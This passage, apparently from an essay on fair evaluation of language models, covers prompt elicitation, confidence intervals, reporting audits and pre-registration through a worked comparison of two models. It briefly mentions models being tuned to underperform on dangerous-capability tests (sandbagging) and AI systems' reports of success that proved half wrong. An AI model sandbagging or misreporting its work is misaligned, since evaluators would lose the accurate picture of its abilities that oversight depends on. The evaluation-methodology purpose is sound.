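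2. State the claims. "A is better than B" is too vague to test. She writes down two claims instead: that B finds more faults with a prompt written for neither model, and that A finds more when each model has the best prompt that five days of work can produce. Both could be true.
3. Fix the search budget and set aside the final tasks. Each model gets five working days and 40 prompts, and two engineers divide their time equally between the models. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Splitting the 100 tasks this way would leave about 25 for the final test, too few to tell a ten-point lead from chance. She therefore writes 300 new tasks for tuning and keeps the original 100 for the end.
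4. Run both models with all three prompts. This is a full cross-test, and it uses the same scoring rule throughout.

She then reports the whole table. The 95% intervals show the range of success rates that fit each score reasonably well.

| Prompt | A solves | B solves | Prompts tried | Cost of search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common prompt | 40 (31–50) | 60 (50–69) | 1 | None |
| Tailored to A | 80 (71–87) | 58 (48–67) | 40 | $4,000 |
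| Tailored to B | 42 (33–52) | 70 (60–78) | 40 | $4,000 |

These intervals suit a claim about finding faults in programs of this kind, because they account for the possibility that another 100 programs would have been easier or harder. A second NIST document, AI 800-3, distinguishes such a claim from one about a fixed set of questions. If the evaluator cared only about these 100 programs, the intervals would need to account only for random variation in the models' answers, and would usually be narrower.

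The results support her claim about the common prompt, since a lead of 20 tasks would rarely arise by chance. Her claim about tailored prompts is less certain, and the totals of 80 and 70 aren't enough to judge it. Suppose A alone solved 15 of the tasks and B alone solved five. If the models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time. But if A alone solved 20 and B alone solved ten, which would give the same totals, it would arise about 10% of the time. She should therefore publish the results for each task, as the NIST draft suggests evaluators consider doing.

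The ranking of A and B depends on the comparison rule, but some other conclusions don't. The choice of prompt matters much more for A, whose scores differ by up to 40 tasks between prompts, than for B, whose scores differ by up to 12. B also clearly beats A with either prompt that wasn't written for A. If a third model had solved 95 tasks with every prompt, it would have come first under every rule, and the evaluator could have reported that without conditions.

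### What each reader may claim

A software company that won't tune its prompts should choose B. A company willing to tune them can estimate whether the work will pay for itself. Suppose each fault found saves $5 and the models cost the same to run. A with its own prompt finds 20 more faults per 100 programs than B with the common prompt. That is worth $1 per program, so a $4,000 prompt search pays for itself after 4,000 programs.

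The company should also test the models on its own programs and check the results independently, instead of relying on the system's reports of success. When Grynets and colleagues had AI convert parts of a database and checked 216 of them against a real database, only 108 were demonstrably correct.

A safety evaluator whose threshold is 75 tasks can say that A is able to reach it, and she should recommend safeguards. She can say only that five days of work produced no prompt with which B solved more than 70. The interval for B's best score extends to 78, so B may already exceed the threshold on tasks of this kind with the best prompt found so far.

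A low score without tuning, such as A's 40, is weak reassurance because the tester stops when her test is finished, while an attacker can keep looking for a better setup for as long as the model is worth attacking. The AI Security Institute says that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Testing a model without elicitation can therefore be like testing a much weaker model than the one an attacker will use.

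METR adds that outside evaluators may suspect a developer of adjusting a model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of its dangerous abilities. Active elicitation makes this harder to get away with. A high score without tuning doesn't need the same caution, unless it came from cheating or a leaked answer, because more elicitation could only confirm that the model is dangerous. METR also asks evaluators to declare that any safety margin they used is large enough to cover future improvements in elicitation.

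Repeated runs would help both the company and the safety evaluator. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, because a model that solves 70% of tasks may fail the same 30% every time or fail different ones on each run. The company can send the difficult programs to a person only if the failures are predictable. Random failures are only a nuisance to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked, because he can try again.

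If the controls for cueing have ruled out a hint in A's prompt, a scientist may infer that something about the common prompt prevents A from showing what it can do. She may add that B's failures probably have a different cause, since A's prompt doesn't reduce them. But she can't conclude that A understands programs better than B, because A's ten-task lead may be due to chance or to a search that happened to go better for A.

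### How evaluators report their tests now

Published research often lacks the information that such a table would contain. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers from 2022 onwards that test language models, and had the full text of 4,766. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among 524 papers on models that can reason before answering, 111 (21.2%) disclosed whether reasoning was on.

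The reasoning setting can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. Papers often omit prompts too. Gringras and Salahshoor cite an earlier audit in which only 49.1% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave the exact prompt.

Many papers also draw conclusions much broader than their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about AI in general instead of about the models tested. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, the typical paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the strongest model available at the time. That is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

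The size of this gap is uncertain, because Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume a test date, typically 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model on the index, the gap was only 3.52 points. The assumed dates may exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models. A language model extracted most of the data, which the two researchers checked against a sample they had coded by hand. The audit can't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a better model or setup.

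Finding the details can take a lot of work even when they are public. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) searched both the papers and their code repositories. It was meant to cover 15 papers, but for at least one, the accessible pages didn't contain enough information to score five basic items.

Companies' safety reports vary just as much. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute examined eight developers' leading models. It found reported elicitation methods for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but none for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. OpenAI said it had used custom training, scaffolding and prompting where relevant, but did not say in which tests. These models are now old, and developers may document their newer ones better.

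Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist based on settings such as the exact model version, date, reasoning mode, tools and prompting strategy. These details would let a reader repeat a test. To judge whether a comparison was fair, the reader would also need to know how many setups the evaluators tried on each model and how they chose among them.

### Cost, rankings and flattering figures

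Testing every model with every prompt becomes expensive as the number of models grows. Ten models, each with its own tailored prompt, plus one common prompt make 110 combinations to test instead of ten. At $4,000 per search, finding the ten tailored prompts would cost another $40,000. The International Network acknowledges that outside evaluators often have few resources, but leaves open which of its practices they should prioritize.

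To save money, the evaluator could run a short prompt search for every model, followed by a longer one for those that respond well or come close to a threshold. This would be safer than testing every model with the common prompt and tuning only the leaders, which would have eliminated A before anyone looked for a prompt that suited it. She could also restrict cross-testing to models whose order affects her decision. A short search can still miss a model that needs an unusual prompt, so she should say which models received only the short search.

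An evaluator who publishes a whole table also gives up the single ranking that many readers want. Readers will probably take one number from the table anyway, as happened with GPT-6 Astra's two scores. The evaluator can make this less misleading by naming one main score for her stated purpose and including the setup with it, for example "70 with the best of 40 prompts". Readers with a different purpose can use the rest of the table. A ranking published without the rule behind it is easier to read, but for A and B it would lead many buyers to choose the wrong model.

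The most serious objection is that a table with six scores lets everyone choose a flattering one. A's developer can accurately advertise a lead of 80 to 70, and B's can accurately advertise a lead of 60 to 40. Developers may prefer low scores when the test measures dangerous abilities. METR therefore treats it as a sign of manipulation if the score drops significantly when evaluators exclude or repeat runs with supposedly spurious failures.

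Registering the plan in advance makes it harder to choose which score to report after seeing the results. The evaluator files a dated document that states the ability being tested, the permitted help, the budget, the comparison rule and the main score. She can't list the prompts because she hasn't found them yet, but she can specify how she will choose among them. Grynets and colleagues also store a digital fingerprint of each plan, which reveals any later alteration, and their method rules out comparing results obtained under different conditions.

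Registering a comparison in advance makes later changes to the plan visible, though it doesn't prevent them. Starace registered his comparison of harnesses, so readers can see that he planned to turn on extended reasoning and to run a further test on held-out questions, but did neither. They can also see that he wrongly expected the harness that plans first to do best on tasks that involve reading files.

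A developer could still try both prompts privately, find out which rule favours its model, and then register that rule. The International Network describes registration as approving the experiments before anyone starts setting up the model for testing, but outsiders can't easily check that order when the model is already on sale. If an independent body kept the final tasks, the developer couldn't rehearse on them, though it could still learn a lot from similar tasks of its own. The registered plan should therefore commit the evaluator to publishing every score in the table, whichever one she names as the main result.
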